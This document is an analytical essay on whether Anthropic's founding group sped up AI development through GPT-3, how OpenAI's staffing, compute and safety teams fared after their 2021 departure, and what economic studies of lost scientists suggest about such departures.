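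The claim about Google is too strong. Google published PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and Cottier knew of no language model that had cost more to train. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a model of nearly the same size six months before PaLM. So several companies were willing to pay for one very large model before ChatGPT, even if they were not yet willing to reorganise around such models. But nobody repeated OpenAI's increase in compute. GPT-3 used more than a hundred times the compute of GPT-2, while PaLM, which used the most compute of GPT-3's successors, used about eight times as much as GPT-3.

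The better test is what other laboratories were doing before May 2020. In January of that year Google described Meena, a chatbot trained with about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's total. Compute for the largest language models was then growing six- to twelvefold a year, so a threefold increase would take about five to seven months. In February Microsoft announced a model of 17 billion parameters, the largest dense language model until GPT-3. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that someone else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do so before OpenAI did. She could not say when, because she did not know whether Google would have made it a priority.

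DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months. This looks like the strongest evidence that others were close, but it doesn't show that a laboratory with no link to OpenAI would have moved as fast, because DeepMind benefited from both a former OpenAI employee and OpenAI's published work on GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving had brought his memo on large language models with him from OpenAI. According to Hao, he argued in it that such models should be scaled up and that a system could acquire general intelligence from language alone. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling soon after he arrived, in order to use the models for safety research, and that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push".

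Irving's move, however, suggests that at least one person outside the founding group could make the case for scaling successfully. He held much the same view of scaling as Amodei and helped persuade a second laboratory to act on it, although he had learned that view in the same place as Amodei.

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 17 months. He also estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of 1 to 18. The 11 months are a weighted average of three estimates. Extending past trends in training compute suggests that a model of that size would have come 25 months later (weight 0.3). Adjusting for the largest projects, which always run ahead of the trend, cuts this to 2 months (weight 0.5). A researcher at a safety laboratory guessed that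 GPT-3 had pushed others forward by about a year (weight 0.2). Because these estimates vary from 2 to 25 months, the range of 5 to 17 is too narrow, and Cottier acknowledged that it probably should be wider.

None of the people supplying this evidence is neutral. Anthropic's Jack Clark gave feedback on Cottier's study. An Anthropic researcher who joined in 2021 has rejected the accelerationist charge and said that Hao is not a reliable source on the company. That objection is weaker for her reporting on Google and Facebook, where Anthropic's reputation is not at stake. One opponent of the charge, who thinks it good that people worried about AI's dangers work at the frontier, conceded that releasing GPT-3 clearly accelerated AI development. A delay of several months to about two years without GPT-3 fits most of the evidence. The critic's "few years" is possible for a product like ChatGPT,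 which also required someone to turn the model into something the public would use, but it is hard to defend for the model itself.

Even if the critic is right, the charge concerns what the founding group did at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. By the time they left, the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws were public. Public interest had soared in July 2020, when OpenAI let outsiders try the model and many posted their results on Twitter. Rethink Priorities ranked this publicity as the biggest factor that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, ahead of donated compute and free software. The founders' willingness to bet on larger models was unusual in 2019, but by 2021 it was spreading quickly, and a laboratory that wanted a model like GPT-3 no longer needed any of them to argue for it.

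To build a successor as far beyond GPT-3 as GPT-3 was beyond GPT-2, someone would have had to make that argument again, for a far larger sum. Amodei had won it the first time with the support of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who all stayed at OpenAI.

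## OpenAI's work after the departures

OpenAI built GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, without the founding group. It finished pretraining the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a little over two years after Dario Amodei left. No rival had released a language model as good by then. OpenAI's published credits for its models show who did the work, but they are weaker evidence of whether the founding group would have done it sooner.

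### What became of GPT-3's authors

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), has 31 authors. Eight of them also co-wrote Anthropic's first large research paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). The contributor list at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best guide to which of the other 23 stayed at OpenAI.

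| What GPT-3's authors did next | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Joined Anthropic in 2021 | 8 | Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish |
| Worked on GPT-4 | 18 | Ryder, Radford, Sutskever, Hesse, Berner and 13 others |
| Stayed at OpenAI but not credited on GPT-4 | 1 | Dhariwal |
| Not credited on GPT-4 and probably gone by then | 4 | Child, Herbert-Voss, Subbiah, Ziegler |

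Prafulla Dhariwal belongs in a separate row because *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) names him as the lead for combining text, images and sound in a later model. So OpenAI kept at least 19 of the 31, and about a quarter went to Anthropic.

The loss was much heavier among the people who ran the training. Brown and colleagues credit the pretraining experiments to Brown, Mann, Dario Amodei and Nick Ryder, and only Ryder stayed at OpenAI. Of the seven people who built the large models and the software for training them, he is the only one among GPT-4's core pretraining staff. Brown, Mann and Amodei were at Anthropic, and Daniel Ziegler had gone to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Dhariwal was working on other kinds of model, and Jeffrey Wu worked on GPT-4's later training on human feedback. OpenAI therefore kept most of the people named on the paper but needed a nearly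 new team for the largest runs.

### The people who trained GPT-4

OpenAI lists 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining, with Jakub Pachocki as overall lead. At least nine of them had worked at OpenAI before the split. Christopher Berner, Chris Hesse and Ryder co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba co-founded the company, and Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi and Michael Petrov co-wrote its 2019 paper on a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

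Six more appear in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex. They may have joined before or shortly after the split. Of the remaining three, only Trevor Cai, who led the work on training speed, is clearly a later recruit. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, credits him with helping to design that model.

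OpenAI mostly filled the gap from within. Pachocki's background suggests that the pool of possible successors extended beyond people who had trained GPT-3-like models. The Dota system was a far smaller network than GPT-3 and learned by playing against itself, but its training run lasted ten months and used a great many machines. Keeping such a run going teaches some of the same skills as training a large language model, and Pachocki and Sidor had learned them at OpenAI before any of the founding group left.

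Many more people also gained this experience. OpenAI lists 24 people under the heading "training run babysitting" who monitored GPT-4's pretraining and dealt with faults. Three of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

Some of what the founding group knew had also become a written method. Engineers cannot adjust the settings of a very large model by trial and error, because each attempt costs too much. GPT-4's developers instead wanted small models to predict how the large one would turn out. They used the simple scaling law with one added term,

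L = a × C^(−b) + c,

where c is error that no amount of compute can remove. They estimated a, b and c from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made their prediction shortly after the large run began, and found that the final error came out very close to it. The formula comes from a 2020 paper led by Tom Henighan, who was at Anthropic by then. Ryder and Hesse had co-written it and were still at OpenAI.

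OpenAI could also predict how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but it overestimated GPT-4's score on the easiest problems. On some other tasks, results had got worse as models grew and then improved with GPT-4, a reversal that no simple curve would have predicted. Still, a team that can forecast the results of its largest training run from much smaller ones depends less on people with good intuitions about large runs.

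### From Codex to GPT-4

OpenAI tested both Codex and GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written by Chen and colleagues, so the two models' scores can be compared. The percentages below are for a single attempt at each problem.

| Date | Event | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | 0% |
| July 2021 | OpenAI publishes Codex | 28.8% |
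| January 2022 | OpenAI announces InstructGPT | |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-3.5 | 48.1% |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes pretraining GPT-4 | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 67.0% |

People who had left contributed a good deal to OpenAI's first two products after the split. Chen and colleagues list Kaplan, Joseph, McCandlish and Dario Amodei as Anthropic staff who worked on Codex while at OpenAI. Kaplan was one of six lead authors who contributed equally. The team collected the training data, public code from 54 million software projects, in May 2020, months before anyone resigned. Codex had only 12 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so building it did not show whether OpenAI could still carry out a record-breaking training run.

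OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it followed instructions better. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3. Askell and Paul Christiano contributed to the work before leaving OpenAI and are co-authors of the InstructGPT paper. Brown and Dario Amodei had also helped to develop the technique.

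A laboratory can look productive for a year after losing people because it is still finishing their projects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are better tests of how OpenAI did without Anthropic's founding group, because both came late enough that the group cannot have done much of the hands-on work.

### Why GPT-4 took so long

OpenAI published GPT-3 fifteen months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. GPT-4 finished training 27 months after GPT-3's publication, or about 34 months after GPT-3 finished training if Cottier is right that OpenAI completed that training seven months before publishing. The computers are a better explanation for the slower pace than the departures.

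OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 64 times GPT-3's total. Each of the ten thousand V100 chips in Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer had a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. If they ran at 21 percent of that speed, as GPT-3's did, the machine could do about 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, training takes

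- about two weeks for GPT-3: 3.14 × 10^23 / 2.6 × 10^17 ≈ 1.2 million seconds
- about two years and five months for GPT-4: 2 × 10^25 / 2.6 × 10^17 ≈ 77 million seconds.

Even at the 47 percent that Meta's engineers reported, GPT-4 would have occupied the whole machine for more than a year. Whatever its staff, OpenAI could not have produced GPT-4 on that machine in 2021 unless it was willing to do almost nothing else. GPT-4 needed newer chips and far more money. Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million.

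When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said that over the previous two years it had rebuilt its training software from scratch and designed a new supercomputer with Microsoft. About a year earlier, it had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the system and found and fixed some bugs. It said the GPT-4 run was then unusually stable. This explanation of the wait is the company's account of its own success, but it is consistent with the compute calculations.

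The two years before March 2023 began in spring 2021, just after the founding group left. OpenAI may have rebuilt the software because the old version could not run on a much larger machine, in which case it would have needed to do so even if no one had left. It may also have done so partly because three of the people who had built the old version were gone. OpenAI has not explained the decision in enough detail to tell which reasons applied.

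If compute was the bottleneck, the departures could still have delayed OpenAI in two ways. First, more experienced engineers might have found the bugs faster. But OpenAI finished GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August, so testing, repair and training took only about half a year, and a better team could have saved only part of that. Second, Amodei had pushed for the largest possible run with GPT-3, and if he had stayed, he might have pressed Microsoft harder for a larger machine, or pressed for it earlier. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted larger models, so the order can't have depended on him alone.

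### Growth and hiring

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that roughly 100 people there worked on capabilities research, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Together they made up around half the organisation, which implies about 290 staff, up from about 100 when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Press reports put the number at about 375 in January 2023.

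In that time OpenAI recruited far more people than it had lost, including some with rare experience:

- From DeepMind it hired Cai and Jack Rae, who had worked on both Gopher and Chinchilla, the model that corrected the founding group's scaling laws.
- From Google it hired Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus and Luke Metz in 2022. OpenAI credits Zoph with overall leadership of the training that followed GPT-4's pretraining, and the other two with leading parts of it.
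- From the volunteers around EleutherAI it hired Leo Gao, who had led the making of the group's public collection of training text, and Ben Wang, who had trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Gao worked on GPT-4's data, and Wang designed part of its handling of long texts.

The five from DeepMind and Google did not add to the number of people at the frontier, and DeepMind lost two people who knew from experience how to train a very large model well. Gao and Wang did add to it, because they had learned mostly outside the large companies. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J, which Wang had trained on borrowed computers before OpenAI hired him, solved 11.4 percent of the HumanEval problems, while OpenAI's older GPT-3 solved none.

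These are the hires with public records, so they overstate the share that came from rivals. Most of the other 180 or so new staff were less well known, and many did product, legal or support work.

### OpenAI's safety posts

On the safety side, senior staff left first. They were the two Amodeis and the heads of interpretability (Olah), policy (Clark) and alignment (Christiano).

OpenAI filled the alignment post quickly and well. Leike took over in January 2021, and by July he had co-authored the Codex paper. He had worked with Christiano before, so he had the right experience and similar aims. OpenAI names him and Ryan Lowe, who had been on Christiano's team, as alignment co-leads on GPT-4. In policy research, OpenAI relied on existing staff such as Miles Brundage, Girish Sastry and Gretchen Krueger. It also hired Daniel Kokotajlo, and Richard Ngo from DeepMind, to think about how AI might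 develop.

Interpretability had no such successor. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview, Olah said that the largest piece of a network researchers had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. His old team at OpenAI published one more important paper in March 2021. It showed that single units in an image-reading model respond to the same idea in several forms, such as the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "lemon".

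Hilton wrote that most interpretability research at OpenAI then stopped, and that most of Olah's former colleagues who were still there worked on other things. GPT-4's credits support his account. Gabriel Goh, Chelsea Voss and Petrov, who co-wrote the March 2021 paper, are credited with work on long texts, running evaluations and checking hardware. OpenAI did not publish another prominent interpretability paper until May 2023.

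So for about two years, OpenAI had almost no replacement for the interpretability work it had lost, although it had skilled people who had done the work before. It apparently lacked someone who wanted to lead it. Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders left research directions largely to the researchers and would have welcomed anyone talented who proposed a new alignment effort. If he was right, interpretability lapsed because nobody took it up, not because OpenAI decided to drop it. The field as a whole lost much less, because Olah continued the work at Anthropic with new colleagues.

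OpenAI's work on human feedback grew, and its alignment staff went from seven at the end of 2020 to about 30 researchers in August 2022. The two counts may not be comparable, since the seven exclude Olah's group and the 30 include people improving products. In those twenty months the staff published a method for summarising whole books, a model that looked up answers on the web, InstructGPT, and models trained to criticise their own output. Not everyone regards all of this as safety work, and a commenter on Hilton's post complained that OpenAI presented training a model not to give offence as important alignment research. InstructGPT also led to ChatGPT, which did more than anything else to speed up commercial AI.

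### How many safety staff OpenAI lost

Hilton also denied that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. The main alignment team, excluding interpretability, had seven members in late 2020. Four were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none of the seven was at Anthropic. The four were evidently Lowe, Voss, Wu and Long Ouyang, who all co-wrote the team's 2020 paper on summarising text and appear in GPT-4's credits.

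Several readers objected. One called the claim technically true but quite misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Hilton was writing, agreed that it was literally true but thought readers would draw the wrong conclusion. He said many people had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety and taken all sorts of jobs there, including engineering. When Dario Amodei left, many of them followed him or went elsewhere because they no longer expected to do much for safety at OpenAI. Habryka had heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four best engineers. That is hearsay, but the GPT-3 paper's pretraining credits suggest the share was even larger.

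Howie Lempel's list of departures supports Habryka. Besides the senior people, it includes Danny Hernandez from the policy team and Kamal Ndousse, who both co-authored Anthropic's 2021 paper. They bring the number of named people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic in the first wave from eleven to thirteen.

Hilton and Habryka both have their facts right, because they counted different people. None of the seven members of the alignment team went to Anthropic. But all four people who led or oversaw OpenAI's technical safety teams (Christiano, Olah and the two Amodeis) left, three of them for Anthropic. Hilton's count is the better guide to how much research the remaining staff could do, while Habryka's is about who could object when the company wanted to move fast. A former employee in the same discussion wrote that plenty of safety-minded staff had opposed decisions that sped up AI, and that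 this was a reason for many departures, though not directly for his own. Leike, who joined in January 2021, could replace Christiano as a research leader, but as a newcomer he could not have had the standing of a vice president who had helped build GPT-3.

Hilton was an employee, and Altman and Murati reviewed his draft. He later added that many of his claims no longer hold, and warned in March 2026 that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements. He still roughly stands by his 2024 review of how accurate the post had been at the time. The record from former staff may be biased too. Another commenter pointed out that some of them had signed agreements not to criticise the company, so their lack of complaints means little.

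### Anthropic's first models

The founding group's progress shows how much of OpenAI's knowledge had left with them. They started in January 2021 without their own computers or OpenAI's code, and one forum commenter guessed that they had matched GPT-3 within about six months.

The firmest evidence is a December 2021 paper in which Askell and colleagues described seven models trained much like GPT-3. The largest had 52 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is 38 percent of GPT-3's compute and above Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model, although his list does not include the model.

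DeepMind's formula for a model's error predicts about 2.00 for GPT-3 and about 2.01 for Anthropic's model, so the two should have been almost equally good at predicting text. Anthropic's model was smaller, but training it on a third more text should have nearly made up for that. The formula is only approximate for another company's data, and a tenth of Anthropic's text was computer code. Askell and colleagues did not test the two models side by side.

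By December Anthropic had run many experiments on the model, including comparisons in which hired workers judged its answers, so it had probably trained the model by early autumn at the latest. That may have taken only six months, and eleven is a safe upper limit. Meta, a far richer company, took 23 months after GPT-3's publication to produce its own copy. Anthropic had advantages that OpenAI lacked in 2019: better chips, public tools, and public training text, some of it from EleutherAI. But every newcomer in 2021 had the same advantages, and few were as quick.

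The paper's credits list Brown as the lead on infrastructure, with Joseph, Henighan and Andy Jones as core contributors. McCandlish led pretraining, often with Kaplan, and Mann led data collection. Five of these seven had co-written the GPT-3 paper, and Joseph had also come from OpenAI. But nine of the paper's 22 authors had no known history at OpenAI, including Jones, who was central to the software for running the finished models, and Yuntao Bai, who ran many of the main experiments. Newcomers who worked alongside experienced people were useful within months, and OpenAI's recruits could likewise learn from Ryder, Hesse and Pachocki.

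The founding group's head start did not last. Anthropic had a first version of its assistant Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for months, then released it to the public in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model. Two years after the split, OpenAI's machines, money and remaining staff mattered more than the founding group's knowledge. The comparison is uneven, because Anthropic had raised much less money by then and had delayed Claude's release, but GPT-4's lead still makes it hard to argue that OpenAI could not manage without the people it lost.

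### The missing comparison

OpenAI's success after 2021 shows that it could survive the departures, but they may still have slowed it down. If they had delayed GPT-4 by six months, OpenAI would still have released the best language model in the world and would look just as successful today.

Settling the matter would require comparing OpenAI with a version of itself that had the same compute and money and much the same recruits, but in which Anthropic's founding group had stayed. No other company comes close to that. Google had at least as much compute and announced nothing of GPT-4's standard until December 2023, but it had different priorities and was also losing researchers. Anthropic had the founding group but lacked comparable compute.

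Judging by the public dates, a reasonable guess is that the departures delayed GPT-4 by between zero and six months. The delay would be longer only if the founding group would have persuaded OpenAI and Microsoft to build the new supercomputer sooner. The two companies could narrow this range because they know when the machine was ready and how much of it stood idle. If it was busy from the first day, OpenAI was limited by its chips, and extra engineers would have changed little. If it stood idle for weeks while staff repaired the software, Brown or Mann might have saved that time.

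## Studies of leading scientists lost in other fields

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done if Anthropic's founders had stayed, but economists have studied the loss of scientists in other fields. They look at events that removed a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the work, mostly sudden deaths and political purges. Resignations are harder to learn from. A researcher may resign because a project is failing, and that failure may also be why the remaining colleagues then produce less.

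The studies of deaths use a method economists call difference-in-differences. They pair each person who lost a colleague with a similar person who did not, and compare the changes in their output. If scientists who lost a colleague go from 10 papers a year to 9.5, while their counterparts go from 10 to 10.3, the estimated loss is 0.8 papers a year, or about 8 percent. The counterparts provide an estimate of what would have happened without the death, and OpenAI's history has no such comparison group.

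### What collaborators lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; journal version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed 5,267 coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. The coauthors' yearly output, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal, fell by about 8 percent compared with their counterparts'. Output written without the dead scientist also fell, by about 5 percent, so the coauthors had lost more than their joint projects. The drop took three or four years to show clearly, and there was no sign of a recovery.

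Azoulay and his colleagues tested several explanations for the drop in output and concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. The quarter of coauthors whose topics were most similar to the dead scientist's lost about 17 percent of their output, against 6 or 7 percent for the rest. Working at the same institution made no difference. If the coauthors had mainly lost a partner with particular skills, the closest and most recent collaborators should have lost the most output, but their extra losses were small and statistically insignificant. If they had lost a patron, the effect should have been larger when the dead scientist had ties to the panels that award government grants, but it was not.

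The estimated decline shrank as the study developed. A December 2007 draft by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang covered 137 deaths and estimated a decline of 8 to 18 percent. Their December 2008 version covered 161 deaths and estimated 5 to 10 percent, and the final version, with 112 deaths, estimates 5 to 8 percent. The coauthors were all faculty members, so the study leaves out most students and laboratory staff, the people most like a junior engineer at OpenAI.

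Estimates for other fields are mostly larger. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) measures the loss for American inventors and collects figures for three sciences. The physics and chemistry figures come from Fabian Waldinger's work on the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, most of them Jewish, starting in 1933. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) uses data he compiled on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938.

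| Who lost a collaborator | Fall in the survivors' output |
|---|---|
| Coauthors of eminent life scientists | 8% |
| Coauthors of eminent immunologists | 16% |
| German physicists whose coauthor the Nazis dismissed | 13% |
| German chemists whose coauthor the Nazis dismissed | 16.5% |
| American patent inventors, after eight years | 15% |

Waldinger found no such loss among people who had merely worked in the same department as a dismissed scientist.

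These figures suggest that OpenAI lost more than the people who left. At least 19 GPT-3 authors stayed. If each produced 8 to 16 percent less for some years, OpenAI lost the equivalent of another one and a half to three researchers' output, in addition to the eight authors who went to Anthropic.

OpenAI's true loss may have been smaller, because the founding group kept working and publishing. If the coauthors of dead scientists became less productive mainly because they lost a source of new ideas, OpenAI's staff were better off, since they could read Anthropic's papers. They also kept the code the group had written. But OpenAI lost many collaborators at once, while the studies of deaths measure the loss of one. If eight losses of 8 percent compounded, someone who had worked closely with all eight would lose about half of their output (1 − 0.92^8 ≈ 0.49). That seems implausible for the GPT-3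 authors who helped build GPT-4, so the losses probably do not compound in this way.

### What newcomers lose

People at the start of their careers may suffer more. In a 2010 paper on mathematics, Waldinger found that doctoral students did worse later in their careers if the purge had removed their department's best professors. The research-data company Clarivate contrasts this with his results for established scientists.

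The closest study of AI researchers, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), is also about students. It covers AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities they left later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Unlike deaths, these departures were not accidental, and companies may have recruited from universities that were changing in other ways. Gofman and Jin checked for this and thought it an unlikely explanation. But start-ups are an indirect measure of research, and no study of this kind follows the colleagues of people who left one AI company for another.

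The departures probably hurt newcomers at OpenAI less than similar departures hurt students in a university department. A doctoral student depends on one or two professors for several years, whereas OpenAI's recruits had several experienced colleagues to learn from and could practise on real training runs.

### Who fills the space

A scientist's death also affects people who never worked with them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died. They used a program that matches articles by topic to define each subfield, and compared these subfields with 31,142 others in which an eminent scientist was still alive.

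After a leading scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the smaller percentage increase among everyone else could outweigh the collaborators' decline. Within five years, that increase had fully made up for the decline. Total activity rose by about 5 percent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

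The new papers came mostly from outsiders who had written little or nothing in the subfield before, and less from the dead scientist's established competitors. The number of papers that later ranked among the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

Eminent scientists seem to have discouraged newcomers simply by being in the field. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked anyone directly. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially distinguished figure. Newcomers also seemed more reluctant to enter where the remaining researchers formed a close circle or where the scientist's former collaborators had influence over grants and journals, though many of these differences were not statistically significant.

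This finding does not show that scientists are replaceable, because the counts leave out the dead scientist's own papers, before and after the death. The newcomers made up for what the collaborators stopped writing, but the study does not show that they made up for what the scientist would have written. Many of the newcomers had been working on something else, so other subjects may have lost papers. Azoulay and his coauthors also warn against applying the result to "big science", where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work.

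Training large language models fits that description well. An outsider to a biomedical subfield may need only a laboratory and a grant, while EleutherAI's volunteers stopped at a model of 20 billion parameters mostly because they lacked chips. Only organisations with a great deal of compute could enter the founding group's area of research in 2021, and several of them, such as Google and DeepMind, already employed many AI researchers. They differed from the typical newcomer in the life sciences, who brought fresh ideas from another subject.

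AI researchers tend to publish quickly, so five years is probably too long an estimate of the time rivals would need to catch up with a published result. The methods behind GPT-3 were public, and a dozen similar models followed within 27 months. Five years may be a better estimate for unpublished results, and by 2023 OpenAI was withholding even the size of GPT-4.

Unlike a scientist who dies, the founding group also kept working on its subject. Olah, for example, went on leading interpretability research at Anthropic, so anyone his presence had discouraged had no more reason to enter the field than before. His departure left a gap only inside OpenAI, where nobody filled it for about two years. Anyone with an idea and a grant can enter a field, but in a company a current employee has to take up the abandoned subject, or managers have to decide to hire for it.

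### When the number of places is fixed

Scientists who leave may also free places for others. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran's study of the many Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1992, shows how much the number of places matters. Soviet mathematicians had specialised in some subjects far more than Americans had, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who suddenly faced strong competitors with Americans in subjects the newcomers hardly touched.

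Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less afterwards. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The immigrants' work filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. This is probably because universities and journals expanded little, so the newcomers took posts and pages that would otherwise have gone to Americans. However, the study counts published papers, and limited journal space would hold that number down even if mathematicians were proving more theorems.

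Conversely, a departure does a field little harm if someone equally good was waiting for the place. Jaravel and colleagues found a hint of this among inventors. After an inventor died, coworkers who had never shared a patent with that inventor became slightly more likely to be employed and filed slightly more patents. A death may open up a promotion or free equipment for others.

In 2021 the AI industry as a whole was unlike American mathematics in the 1990s. Laboratories were raising money and adding jobs, so few good researchers were waiting for someone to leave. But within OpenAI, roles leading the largest training runs were scarce, because the company could afford only one record-breaking run at a time and only a few people could lead it. When Brown and Amodei left, Pachocki and others moved into roles they might not otherwise have had. To the extent that able people were already waiting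 for those roles, OpenAI lost less than the departing researchers' own output.

### People compared with buildings

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, also compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected German science departments. The Nazi government dismissed scientists from only some departments, and Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed laboratories and lecture halls in only some. He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much output normally varies.

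| Loss to a department | Immediate fall in output | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10 percent of its buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing scientists initially did four times as much damage as losing laboratories. Departments rebuilt their laboratories but did not regain their former output after losing scientists. Dismissing a leading scientist did much more harm than the average dismissal.

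The German departments are the closest parallel to OpenAI among these cases, because Waldinger measured whole institutions that had years to hire successors. The losses were also of similar size, since OpenAI lost at least 13 people and had employed around 100 in 2019. If the parallel held, OpenAI should have been weaker for a long time, which doesn't fit its record after 2021.

Recruitment probably explains the difference. German universities lost their best people under a dictatorship that was driving scientists abroad, and then came a war and the country's division. Few foreign scientists of the same quality would have come. OpenAI had money and a growing reputation, and it hired from DeepMind and Google within two years. The German results show what happens when an institution loses excellent people and cannot attract others.

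Many of the scientists dismissed in the purge continued their research abroad, so Waldinger's figures measure the loss to their departments, not to physics or chemistry. The founding group's move was likewise a greater loss to OpenAI than to AI research.

His comparison with buildings transfers least well to AI. A physicist in the 1930s could do a good deal with modest equipment, but training a large language model takes a lot of compute. But the contrast in recovery times probably applies more widely, since a rich institution can buy machines faster than it can train experts.

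### Knowledge held jointly by a team

Some skills and knowledge are useful only within one collaboration. Two engineers who have trained several models together know which of them notices faults first, what the other means by a vague warning, and when to trust a hunch. Economists call this team-specific capital. It is lost when the collaboration ends, even if both people continue to work.

Jaravel and colleagues used American patent and tax records from 1996 to 2012 to study how an inventor's death affected their co-inventors. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and followed 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of them. For comparison, they matched each dead inventor with a living one of the same age and with the same number of patent applications, and followed that person's co-inventors too. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' co-inventors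 earned about 4 percent less than the comparison group and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

After an inventor died, the number of surviving co-inventors' patents fell by about 9 percent, averaged over all later years. When Jaravel and colleagues counted only patents that did not list the dead inventor, the fall was about 3 percent, so most of the decline came from joint inventions that never happened. Survivors lost little or nothing after the death of a co-inventor who earned much less than they did, and more after the death of a high earner.

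The loss grew steadily with each year since the first joint patent, and four extra years increased it by about as much as the average loss. Inventors in places with many similar specialists found new partners faster, but their losses were just as large. This suggests that partners become valuable mainly through years of working together, since a larger pool of candidates should have reduced the losses if finding the right person were what mattered most. These comparisons are weaker than the main estimate because people choose how early to start working together and where to live, and Jaravel and colleagues do not treat the results as causal.

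For OpenAI, this would mean that hiring equally able people could not immediately restore what it had lost. Ryder had built GPT-3 with Brown, Mann and Amodei, and had to learn to work with a nearly new group. But most of these partnerships were only a few years old. OpenAI also filled many posts with people who already knew each other, so one established team partly replaced another. Pachocki and Sidor, for example, had worked together on the Dota system.

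The founding group kept more of its joint knowledge than any group in the studies of deaths. Brown, Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan could continue their joint work from OpenAI at Anthropic, without spending years building new partnerships. If the group would otherwise have stayed together at OpenAI, these partnerships would have survived without Anthropic. If Kaplan had gone back to Johns Hopkins full-time, Brown to Google and the others to a nonprofit or somewhere else, most of them would have ended. Inventors lost 9 to 15 percent of their patent output when one partnership ended, and the founding group would have lost several at once. Anthropic therefore made the group more productive than it would have been if its members had gone separate ways, even if each had found an equally good job.

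Researchers who move are a better parallel than researchers who die. Sharoni (2023) found that the effect of an inventor's relocation depends on the inventor's network of collaborators. *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, followed leading stock-market analysts who changed employers. The analysts' performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was worst among those who moved without their teammates and those who joined a firm with weaker resources. Analysts who joined a stronger firm did not decline significantly. The result is only suggestive, because the analysts chose when to move and predicting company profits is not much like training a language model.

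Anthropic's founders moved as a team, the most favourable condition in that study, but to a company that did not yet have its own computers, an unfavourable one. They nearly matched GPT-3 within a year but were still behind OpenAI in 2023, which fits both conditions.

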